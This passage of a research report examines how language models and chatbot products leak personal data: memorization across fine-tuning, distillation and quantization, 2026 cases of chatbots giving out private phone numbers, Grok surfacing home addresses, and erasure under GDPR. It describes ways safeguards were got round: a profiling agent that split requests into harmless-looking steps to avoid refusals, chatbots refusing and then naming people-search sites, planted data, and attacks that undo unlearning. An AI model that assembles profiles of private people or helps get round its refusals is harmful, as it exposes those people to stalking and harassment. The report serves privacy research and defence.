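The effect weakened sharply when Li and colleagues used arbitrary pairings in place of real ones. The attack also worked poorly after the researchers applied a method designed to make a model unlearn specific data. It would probably recover far fewer phone numbers than email addresses, since phone numbers are harder to guess from a name. In both this attack and Janus, someone deliberately chooses the fine-tuning data to recover personal details. They show that customization can revive such details, but not that this usually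 happens when a company adapts a model for customer service.

Researchers can easily overstate this kind of recovery, as a recent dispute over books shows. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on an author's work. Given the same plot summary, the model wrote a new passage before fine-tuning but reproduced long stretches of the original book afterward. The paper also reports that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data.

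Cooper calls the method behind that figure invalid. It counts any match of five or more consecutive words, while researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they attribute a match to memorization. The plot summaries could also reveal some of the wording. For a book of 300 excerpts, the procedure would generate 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, so many matches could occur by chance. Cooper still accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can expose earlier memorization. The 50-token standard suits books better than phone numbers, which are much shorter. To test for memorized phone numbers, a researcher needs a list of the true numbers and a control model that was never trained on them, as in the test by Li and colleagues.

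### Distillation and model-written text

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DeepSeek, for example, used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to train models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. The student starts with its own weights, so it does not automatically inherit the teacher's memorized text.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared a teacher model of 12 billion parameters with two models of 1.4 billion, a student distilled from the teacher and a baseline trained in the ordinary way. All three trained on the same million web passages. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the teacher completed the next 50 exactly for 0.33% of passages, the baseline for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. The student also memorized the least in two other model families.

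The difference comes from what each model tries to match. Ordinary training counts only the token that really came next, so a small model may end up memorizing a passage it cannot otherwise predict. A distilled student instead minimizes

Σ P_teacher(v) · log [P_teacher(v) / P_student(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. This asks the student to match the teacher's full range of probabilities. On difficult passages, where a small student cannot match the teacher's certainty, it tends to spread its probability over several tokens and so fails to reproduce the text.

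The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. Developers who lack access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student on text that the teacher writes. When Borkar and colleagues tried this, the student memorized the same share of passages overall, but the number it shared with the teacher and not the baseline rose to 50. A teacher that has memorized a passage may write it out in full, and the student then trains on a copy of the original.

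In the main test, the student also trained on the original passages, so the experiment does not isolate what passes from a teacher to a student that has never seen the page. Such a student could learn Peter W.'s number only if it appeared in the teacher's output. In their second test, the researchers made the teacher more likely to reproduce each passage by giving it the passage's true opening. A developer who collects answers to programming questions would rarely prompt a teacher with anything that leads to Peter W.'s number. However, Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which students typically inherited their teachers' memorization.

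Developers also use model-written text to replace sensitive data or enlarge a training set. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) examines how much this text reveals about the real data behind it. It finds that unusual sequences, which models memorize distinctly, are less likely to leave traces in the text the models generate. This is reassuring for a phone number in an odd context, but less so for details that fit naturally into common kinds of text, such as an email signature. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning on generated text made personal data easier to extract, so using generated text does not guarantee privacy.

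### Merging and compression

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model without further training. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) gives the usual formula,

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ,

where each τ is the change that one round of fine-tuning made and each λ is a number between 0 and 1. The pretrained weights remain at full strength, while the changes shrink. If fine-tuning had suppressed a phone number, merging could in principle bring some of it back by weakening that change. Several changes added together could also disturb the number further. There seems to be no published measurement of which effect wins. The paper itself studies another danger, in which someone contributes a malicious model to a merge in order to steal private data.

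The effect of compression is better understood. Most developers quantize a model before they deploy it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested how this affects passages that three Pythia models were known to have memorized. Reducing the weights to eight bits left at least 97% of those passages recoverable. The table shows the results at four bits with the method that preserved the most. Sasi measures general ability by how well the model predicts ordinary text.

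| Parameters | Memorized passages still reproduced | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

Quantization damaged memorization more than general ability in every case, which fits the idea that exact recall depends on precise weight values. Sasi nevertheless warns developers against relying on quantization for privacy, because the largest model still reproduced most of the passages. Sasi also expects larger models to retain more memorized text, but three sizes are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the middle one retained the least. The results fit a simpler pattern, in which models that keep their general ability also keep their memorized text. Commercial developers choose settings that preserve ability, so they probably preserve much of the memorized text too. Sasi cites separate work showing that pruning,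 which removes weights, also reduces memorization.

Distillation therefore appears to weaken memorization most, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, which still weakens it substantially, and then careful quantization. The tests used different models and text, so their figures are not directly comparable. Each test also covered only one step, while real models may go through several. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, are of models derived in two or more rounds.

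### Why the number of derived models does not measure leakage

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents. The trees vary widely in size. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) counts 4,121 base models and finds that 52 of them (1.26%) account for 80% of all fine-tuned models. The true numbers of descendants may be higher, because the count relies on labels and names that developers apply inconsistently.

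A phone number memorized by one of those 52 models could therefore pass into many others. But the base model has to memorize it first, and training on a page that contains the number does not guarantee that. Borkar and colleagues trained models from three families on identical data and found no overlap in the passages that the families memorized. Their data contained no duplicate passages, and passages repeated many times might have produced more overlap.

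Models built from the same parent also mostly repeat what the parent already contains. If the parent is open, someone looking for personal data can download it and query it directly, which will usually yield more than querying a fine-tuned version. The descendants add almost nothing for that person, however many there are. They matter more when the parent is closed to the public, or when ordinary users come across a detail they were not looking for.

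Many descendants have hardly any users. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* also finds that 249 of 714,018 models received 80% of all downloads. Other descendants cannot output a phone number at all, because their developers fine-tuned them to sort messages by topic or recognize objects in photographs. The expected number of times that a family of models reveals a given detail is

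n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …,

where n is the number of answers a model gives and p is the average chance that one of its answers contains the detail. A thousand unused models add zero to this sum, while a single popular chatbot that gives a billion answers, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the number, adds one. Download counts are only a rough guide to n, since one download may run a product with millions of users and another may sit unopened on a researcher's disk.

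## How personal data reaches people through finished products

Whether a chatbot reveals someone's phone number depends on the whole product as well as on what the model has memorized. Many chatbots now search the web, follow instructions from the company that runs them and refuse some requests. A stranger's number in an answer can therefore come from a web search rather than from training, and a memorized number may never appear because of the company's instructions or a refusal.

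### From question to answer

When a customer asks a chatbot for an online pharmacy's WhatsApp number, the question passes through several layers before the customer reads an answer, and personal data can enter at almost any of them.

The user's question can itself contain personal data. Users paste in emails and messages from other people, and some products add notes from the user's earlier chats. The product can also refuse at this point, for example because the user asks for a named person's home address, but a question about a pharmacy gives no grounds for refusal.

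The company that runs the product adds instructions, ordinary text placed before the user's question in the model's input. These instructions may tell the model not to give out private contact details, but they can also contain personal data, such as the phone number of an employee who handles complaints.

The model then writes its response. If its weights retain a phone number from the web, it can reproduce that number at this stage. It can also make up a number, because it generates likely digits one at a time whether or not it has a real number to recall. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and that training also takes effect at this stage.

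Many products also use retrieval, in which a program looks up information when a user asks a question, often by searching the live web, and gives it to the model. Personal data on a page it finds can appear in the answer even if the page did not exist when the developer trained the model. The company offering the product can limit this by excluding some sites, such as those that sell home addresses.

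Finally, an output filter may check the draft answer by looking for patterns, such as ten digits in a row, or by using a second model to judge the text. But digits alone do not show whether a number belongs to a pharmacy or a private person, and removing every phone number would make the product useless to this customer. A better filter would withhold any number that the retrieved pages do not list for that pharmacy. It would stop most numbers that the model recalled from its training data or made up, but not a false number that somebody had put on a page.

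### Telling four explanations apart

When a chatbot gives out a private person's phone number, there are four likely explanations. The model may have memorized the number from its training data, found it through a live search, or made up a number that happens to belong to someone. Somebody may also have planted false contact details online for chatbots to find. Only memorization supports the claim that training on web data amplifies leaks.

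| Explanation | If someone repeats the question with search off | If someone searches the web for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training data | The number still appears, at least sometimes | It is on a page older than the model's training, unless the page has gone |
| Live web search | The number disappears | It is on a page that is online now |
| Invention | The number still appears, or different wrong numbers do | No page links it to the business in question |
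| Planted details | The number usually disappears | It appears beside a company's name on a page the company does not control |

These tests need many repetitions because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The results can also be misleading. If a model refuses to answer with search off, the refusal doesn't show whether it memorized the number, and a model may produce a memorized number only when the question is worded differently. A model can also memorize a planted number if the number was online before the developer collected the training data.

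Memorization and invention are the hardest to tell apart because both come from the model's weights. One check is to ask for the phone numbers of shops that do not exist. If the private number still comes up, the model is not reproducing a listing for a particular shop, though it might have memorized the number from some other page. The developer can learn more by searching the training data, as OpenAI did for the researchers who extracted text from GPT-2. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial products.

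The number of misdirected calls a person receives also helps indicate whether a chatbot memorized their number. Suppose a country has 100 million possible mobile numbers and half are in use. Half of all invented numbers would then belong to somebody, so one stray call is very weak evidence of memorization. If chatbots invented 10 million numbers there, with every number equally likely, the chance that at least one number would come up eight times or more is only about 1 in 44,000. Eight such calls to one person are therefore probably not the result of uniformly random digits. But models favor some sequences over others, so repeated calls do not prove memorization either.

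### The phone-number cases of 2026

Eileen Guo's May 13, 2026 investigation in *MIT Technology Review* brought wide attention to the problem. According to Novak, Guo describes several people who were flooded with misdirected calls, including the Israeli software developer whose number Gemini gave out. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find someone's personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a short notice about the coverage, describes the research as ongoing.

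The developer's callers were looking for customer service, whereas the Washington researchers study searches for a particular person. Chatbots can refuse to look up a private person, but that does not protect someone whose number they mistakenly give out as a company's.

*'AI gave me your number'* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports a similar case from the same month. A Reddit user wrote that strangers had been calling for over a month to ask for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith, and that every caller had got the number from Google's AI. Cuthbertson gives no independent confirmation of this account. Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards to keep personal content out of its AI search features, and that it removes content when it can verify that the content appeared and broke its policies. It did not say where the number came from. The user had sent Google a formal removal request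 and received no reply.

The range of businesses suggests that the chatbot was using the number as a kind of placeholder. It may have invented the number, or memorized it and attached it to the wrong businesses. A live search could produce the same pattern if a badly made directory listed the number under many trades. The user's post does not include enough detail to show which of these happened.

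The best-documented case involves Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who withheld his surname. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, describes at least eight calls and messages he received between August and October. The first came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy who wanted a refund. When Fernando explained that he was a private individual, she apologized and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and a car wash. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

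A wrong number can expose the personal data of the person who uses it as well as the person it belongs to. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a question about treatment for menopausal symptoms along with her name and photograph.

Nobody has established why the chatbots used Fernando's number. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, Elia (2026) reports that Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving numbers from pages that associate them with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests that a model may be generating the number without drawing on any business listing. In *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, Rueda (2026) describes how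 a model could have learned the number from an old advertisement or directory, but offers no evidence that this happened.

None of these explanations is fully satisfying. An old company listing would explain calls for one business, but not for a pharmacy, a bike shop and a restaurant. Invention would explain the variety, but it would be odd for models from two companies to invent the same number independently, although the evidence for the second company is a single answer. Planting seems unlikely, because a scammer gains nothing by sending customers to an engineer. Perhaps the number appeared in both models' training data on a page that was not about any of these businesses, such as a template for shop websites, and the models attached it to whatever business the user named. If so, the models had memorized the number, even though every answer that contained it was wrong.

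Someone could test this by asking Gemini Flash, with search off, for the WhatsApp numbers of several hundred Spanish shops, some real and some fictional, and counting how often Fernando's number came up. Google could also look for the number in its training data.

Similar mistakes happened before 2026. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that Meta's assistant gave a private person's number to a UK user who had asked for a train company's. In another case, covered by Futurism, strangers added the *Business Insider* reporter Rob Price to a WhatsApp group because Meta's chatbot had given out his number, which they had saved as "Meta AI". The cause of that mistake is also unclear.

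### People looking for a particular person

The source is easier to identify when a user asks about someone by name. The old phone number that ChatGPT gave Novak was in a PDF that anyone could still open, which suggests that ChatGPT found it through live search. For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré tested xAI's chatbot in December 2025 with the names of 33 people who were not public figures, mostly adding only the word "address". Grok returned a correct and current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a correct work address for four. It often listed several people with similar names, and it gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names that Dupré had not requested. xAI did not respond to Dupré.

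These results mostly reflect search, not memorization. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) points out that Dupré's screenshots show a data broker credited as the source of at least some of the addresses. An address Grok finds on a broker's page during the conversation would appear in the answer even if xAI had removed that page from its training data. Grok may still have made those addresses easier to find. Dupré argues that the brokers' sites are crowded and confusing, and that Grok was very good at searching them and matching the results with social media and workplace pages.

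### Planted numbers

Other people deliberately put false information where chatbots will find it. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a test in which a BBC journalist published invented facts in a blog post, and ChatGPT and Gemini quickly repeated them as true. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the post through live search, because developers do not retrain their models each time a new post appears.

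Scammers do the same with customer service numbers. Cuthbertson cites research by the security firm Aurascape, which found scammers posting fake airline numbers in places such as Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, beside phrases that customers are likely to search for. The callers are the victims here, since the numbers belong to the scammers.

It is hard to say how common this is. In a survey that Virgin Media O2 released in April 2026, 13% of British people said "search engines or AI tools" had shown them a fake customer service number. Cuthbertson attributes the figure to AI tools alone, but the survey question combined them with ordinary search. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that 64% of the numbers seven models gave for well-known brands matched the brands' customer service pages. It also calls ChatGPT the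 least accurate model at 68%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 64% unless the agency calculated the two differently. Most of the mismatches could also be outdated company numbers rather than private ones.

### Whether researchers study the wrong risk

In the 2026 cases whose source is reasonably clear, the personal data came from live search. This supports Mireshghallah and Li (2025). Their paper, *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to memorization and too little to other ways that AI products expose people. It divides privacy incidents into five categories.

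| Incident | Whose data | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | Users, and others whose data is public | Reproduces what it memorized |
| Direct leakage of chats, through the provider | Users | Nothing directly |
| Indirect leakage of chats and documents | Users | Passes data on while acting as an agent |
| Inference of personal attributes | Other people | Works out facts such as age or location from other data |
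| Aggregation of personal attributes | Other people whose data is public | Searches for scattered details and combines them |

Leakage of training data is the only category that requires the model to have memorized anything. Dupré's test of Grok is an example of aggregation. In another example, from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. A pet's name is a common answer to the security questions websites ask when someone forgets a password.

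They also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection against direct leakage of chats, leaving less than 8% for the other three categories. The 92% combines two topics, so it does not show how much attention memorization alone receives. A count of papers also cannot establish which harms are most common, since researchers may study memorization because they can measure it. More work on a problem does not mean it is unimportant, either. But the finding does help explain why there are hundreds of measurements of what models memorize and very few of what people encounter in finished products.

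### What an agent can assemble from public traces

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of those few. It distinguishes details that a page states, such as an email address, from those that a model can infer from one source, and from those that emerge only when an agent, meaning a model that can run searches and open pages over many steps, combines several sources.

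In one example of combining sources, an anonymous social media user posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the names covered, and calls it a "first paper". In another post, the user praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city, which has only one university. An agent can work out the user's name by checking the conference's public list of accepted papers for a first author from that university. A model could not have memorized the answer, because no page contains it.

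To measure the risk, Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer, which starts with a person's name and main affiliation. A language model writes search queries and then scores the short preview of each result for relevance (r), new information (n) and likely value (v). The agent opens the page only if

r + n + v ≥ φ,

where φ is a threshold that keeps it from wasting time on poor results. It extracts the useful text and images, checks that the page is about the right person, and adds, updates or deletes entries in a list of facts. The model then reviews the list for gaps and writes new queries.

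The researchers tried this on 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference. They checked the resulting facts by hand and compared the agent with ordinary chatbots and human experts. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Refused | Facts per person | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, search off | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o, search off | 10% | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
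| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search off | 70% | 3.3 | 6.7% | 24 seconds |
| GPT-4o, search on | 0% | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3, search on | 0% | 6.0 | 2.8% | 26 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 30% | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | – | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found roughly 89 true facts and 7 false ones about each person. Chen and colleagues summarize the agent's performance as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. The GPT-4o version finished within ten minutes but refused to profile 9 of the 30 people. The Gemini version took about twice as long. The agent also found and correctly matched photographs much more often than the experts did, with 83% valid for the Gemini version and 40% for the experts.

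The results with search off are the most relevant to training. DeepSeek V3 answered for all 30 people and got no facts right. GPT-4o answered for 27 and also got none right, but its accuracy rose to about 71% with search on. Almost all the correct facts about these people came from live pages, even though Chen and colleagues had chosen researchers for their unusually large public record, which should make them easier than most people to memorize.

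The test shows that someone who asks an ordinary question about a moderately visible person is likely to get little from the model's memory. The weights may still hold details about these people, because the researchers asked about them by name and affiliation, and models often retain details that they produce only when given the text around them. Even with search on, DeepSeek V3 was wrong about 97% of the time.

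Thirty computer scientists are also a poor sample of the general public, since their publications and employers are easy to find. Many of the facts found were probably harmless. The agent may also have split its findings into smaller facts than the experts did, which would exaggerate its lead. But companies have since released much more capable models than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an agent built today would probably do better.

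In a survey of 60 people, respondents rated profiles that combine several sources as more invasive of privacy than single facts. They disagreed widely about whether investigating public information is an invasion at all. Evidently, a person can object to a profile without objecting to any of the searches behind it.

### How often refusals and filters fail

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model refused a request or a filter blocked the answer, so published tests measure the two together. Failure rates vary widely. Grok refused only one of Dupré's 33 requests, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable ones. When Novak asked Grok for his phone number in 2026, it refused even after he claimed it was a matter of life and death. xAI may have tightened its rules between the two tests, or Grok may treat phone numbers differently from home addresses.

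A filter also blocks only what its maker chose to block. Dupré notes that xAI's documentation for Grok described filters for harmful requests but did not list requests for personal information among the requests filtered. xAI's terms of service did forbid users from violating anyone's privacy, which puts the responsibility on the user.

Chen and colleagues found that models refused less often when they could search. With search off, Qwen3 Coder refused 29 of 30 requests and Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 21. With search on, neither refused any. Refusals would protect people more with search on, when the models could find real details, than with search off, when they had almost nothing true to reveal. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack the safeguards to recognize such requests.

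Whether a model refuses also depends on how the user presents the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in its deep research mode, but only one when running inside the IcebergExplorer agent. The agent divides the work into small steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting text from a page. Each step looks harmless by itself, so a refusal that depends on recognizing the purpose of the request can fail.

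Sherman shows that a chatbot can also refuse to give an address and then explain how to get it. He asked four chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?", and all refused. This was an easy test, since he didn't name anyone. But when he asked where else he might look, Gemini named several people-search sites, including one it described as free. ChatGPT mentioned such services in general terms, then listed ten by name when he asked for them. The chatbots added little, since the same information is available through any search engine, but they made it easier to follow.

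Restrictions may also apply in only one direction. Gemini refused to give Novak's phone number, but when he entered a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini identified him. None of the other four chatbots did. A lookup by number can reveal more than a search by name to someone who receives an anonymous call or finds a number on a slip of paper.

None of these refusals would have helped Fernando. His callers had asked a chatbot for the number of a pharmacy or a restaurant, which is the kind of question a chatbot should answer. To protect him, the product would have to check that the number belonged to the business before showing it.

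### Model output that returns to the web

An answer can also become a new web page. Fortune (2025) reported in August that when users shared their conversations with Grok, xAI published them as pages with their own web addresses, which Google's search engine could reach. Mireshghallah and Li put the number of exposed conversations at more than 370,000. Some marketers discussed writing Grok conversations that mentioned their products, hoping to raise their search rankings.

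Some products also store the personal information they assemble. Chen and colleagues describe services that kept showing AI-written profiles of people, including phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts. Each profile is a separate copy of the data, and it may combine details that no single post contained.

In principle, this could turn one leak into many. A chatbot might reveal a private number, and the user might share the conversation online. If a crawler then copied the page and the developer's filters kept it, a future training set would contain another copy of the number, which would make memorization slightly more likely. There seems to be no published case of anyone tracing a personal detail through all these steps.

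Live search is a much faster route, as the BBC journalist's fake blog post showed. If a shared conversation gave Fernando's number as a pharmacy's, a search program would treat it like any other page listing the pharmacy's number. Another company's chatbot could then find the page and repeat the number. That might be how Gemini and ChatGPT came to give out the same number, although nobody has reported finding such a page.

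## Whether a leak can be withdrawn, and who must do it

Deleting Peter W.'s phone number from all six websites would stop new visitors from reading it there, but would not remove it from a crawler's archive, a training set that somebody had already downloaded, or the weights of a model that had memorized it. A different person or company would have to remove it in each case, and some of them would never learn that he had asked.

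| Where the number is | Who can act | What they can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original page | The website's owner | Delete or edit the page | Copies that others made |
| Search results | The search company | Drop the link from searches for his name | The page itself |
| A training dataset | Its host, and everyone with a copy | Delete the record | Other people's copies, and models already trained |
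| A model's weights | The developer | Retrain the model, or try to make it unlearn the number | Older versions of the model |
| A hosted chatbot | The company that runs it | Block the number in answers | The number in the weights |
| A downloaded or derived model | Each person who has a copy | Replace or delete the copy | Every copy whose holder does nothing |

A search engine keeps an index that links words to web addresses, so it can remove a result by deleting an entry. Europeans have been able to ask for this since the *Google Spain* judgment. Staufer reports that Google receives requests to delist an average of 47,000 addresses a month, 84% of them from private individuals. Applicants must supply the page's address and proof of identity, and Google often refuses. It approves between 48.2% and 96.8% of requests in sensitive categories such as home addresses and ethnicity, but only 3.4%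 to 34.4% in others, including professional information and pages the applicants wrote themselves. Peter W. posted his own details for professional purposes, so Google might well refuse his request.

A trained model has no such index. Its weights contain no entry for Peter W. or link to his six pages, and the weights that produce his number also help produce everything else the model writes.

### Retraining, unlearning and output suppression

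The surest remedy is to delete the number from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), cite research for the claim that this is the only certain way to remove specific data. The new model might still guess a fact such as a person's citizenship, but it is unlikely to guess a phone number unless the developer missed a copy.

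Retraining a model for every request would be very expensive. *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets* (Winograd, 2023), a law journal article, estimates that retraining could cost millions of dollars, in addition to the energy used and possible downtime. A developer could batch requests, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, typically allows one month for an erasure request, with a possible extension of two more months. To meet that limit by retraining alone, the developer would have to pretrain a new model at least every three months and withdraw the old one each time. Leaving a page out of the next model's training data costs much less, because the developer will pretrain that model anyway. The number disappears from the product when the new model replaces the old one, provided that no other copy of the page gets into the new training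 set.

A developer can also plan for deletion by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. To remove a page, the developer retrains only the model trained on that page. With 20 equal parts, that would take about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But Peter W.'s six pages could be in six different parts, which would raise the share to 30%. Each model is also trained on much less text.

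Most research therefore concerns approximate machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer chooses a forget set, the text to remove, and a retain set, the text whose effects should stay. A simple version continues training so as to lower

L(retain set) − λ · L(forget set),

where L is the model's loss and λ sets how hard the training pushes against the forgotten text. If Peter W.'s page is in the forget set, the digits of his number become less probable after the words that preceded them. If λ is too small, the number survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at other things. Staufer also describes methods that look for the particular weights behind a fact and edit them, and others that train a student model on text without the unwanted data. None of these approximate methods comes with a guarantee.

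All of them require the developer to know what to remove. Someone who wants Google to delist a page can send its address, but can't identify a fact in a model's weights that way. Peter W. would first have to find out that the model had retained his number. The developer would then need the number, and preferably the passages around it, to build the forget set. Staufer designed the WikiMem test partly to identify which facts about a person a model has retained before anyone tries to remove them.

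Unlearned content can also return. Staufer cites several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly removed information by training the model a little further or wording prompts to get around its restrictions. Experiments on artificial grammar by Luo and colleagues suggest a reason, since their models stopped using a rule long before their internal representations of it decayed. But the attack that Li and colleagues used to revive partly forgotten email addresses worked poorly after unlearning. Unlearning can evidently make extraction harder, but a developer that offers it as proof of erasure would have to show that the number stays gone after others fine-tune the model.

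Winograd cites research suggesting that unlearning can also make a model more vulnerable to extraction and membership inference. If the model is open, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and look for what the developer tried to hide. Borkar and colleagues found that even when they retrained a model, deleting some people's addresses exposed those of others.

Output suppression blocks the number in the finished product without changing the model's weights. It is quick and inexpensive, and it works whether the number came from training or from a live search. But King and Saade point out that a developer has to keep the information it wants to block. They also expect suppression to work much better for social security numbers, which have a fixed format, than for topics such as mental health, where a filter would either miss disclosures or block harmless answers. Anyone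 who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, those rights may apply to the weights. Otherwise, people can exercise them only over the training data and the finished product's inputs and outputs.

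*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models store no personal data. A typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the paper, none of these tokens identifies anyone, and the model's weights record only how tokens relate, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. The paper contrasts this with identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, which exist to point to a particular thing or person.

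HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but doubts that this changes the legal answer. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The paper argues that extraction takes expertise and time, that an attacker needs the original training data to confirm the result, and that getting around a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. It cites research that put the cost of one attack at $200, but says this figure covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

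The argument from tokens is weak, because the single digits in an ordinary file don't identify anyone either, yet the file contains a phone number if they appear in the right order. When GPT-2 completes Peter W.'s number, it reproduces an order that general patterns of language could not supply. The argument about effort is stronger, because nobody has shown a practical way to extract anything about most people in a training set. But an attacker does not always need the training data to check a result. Carlini and colleagues first confirmed theirs by searching the web, and a person can recognize their own phone number.

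Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. According to HmbBfDI, Denmark's data protection authority had already compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself. By contrast, A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that another German regulator said in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data.

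The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work out common positions, answered the question that December at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a general rule that trained models are anonymous. It says that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, which answers Hamburg's point about tokens. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, cannot be anonymous.

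For all other models, the EDPB sets a two-part test. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the training data, the cost and time involved, other information available to an attacker, and current technology. A model that anyone can download needs stronger resistance to attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

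A low average rate of leakage would not satisfy this test. In the Enron experiments, for example, email addresses repeated many times leaked far more often than those that appeared once. A developer with similar results could fail even if its model rarely leaks overall, because of the people whose addresses were repeated. A model that passes can also fail later if researchers find a better attack. The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about the same evidence.

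### When one company trains a model and another deploys it

Suppose a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data, and a bank uses that model in its customer service chatbot. In Hamburg's view, the developer's violation does not affect the bank's right to use the model, and the bank can keep the model on its servers without any duty under data protection law because the model stores no personal data. The bank still has to answer requests about what customers type in and what the chatbot says about people, and it should add its own measures against extraction to the developer's.

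If the model retains personal data, the EDPB expects more of the bank, which should check before deployment whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. It should be more thorough when the planned use poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law, but the EDPB says this declaration may not be conclusive. If the bank's legal basis for using the model is "legitimate interest", its interests must be weighed against those of the people affected. Unlawful training counts against the bank in that weighing, and filters that the bank cannot remove may count in its favor.

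A regulator can impose measures on the developer that range from a fine to an order to erase the unlawfully used records. If erasing only those records is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. The developer may also have to tell the companies that use its model about the erasure. It can do this when they are paying customers, but when thousands of strangers have downloaded the model, it may not know whom to tell, and an order against the developer does not delete their copies.

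If the developer instead makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation does not carry over to the bank. The EDPB warns that asserting anonymity is not enough. The rule still gives developers a good reason to reduce memorization, because a model that passes the anonymity test is much easier to sell.

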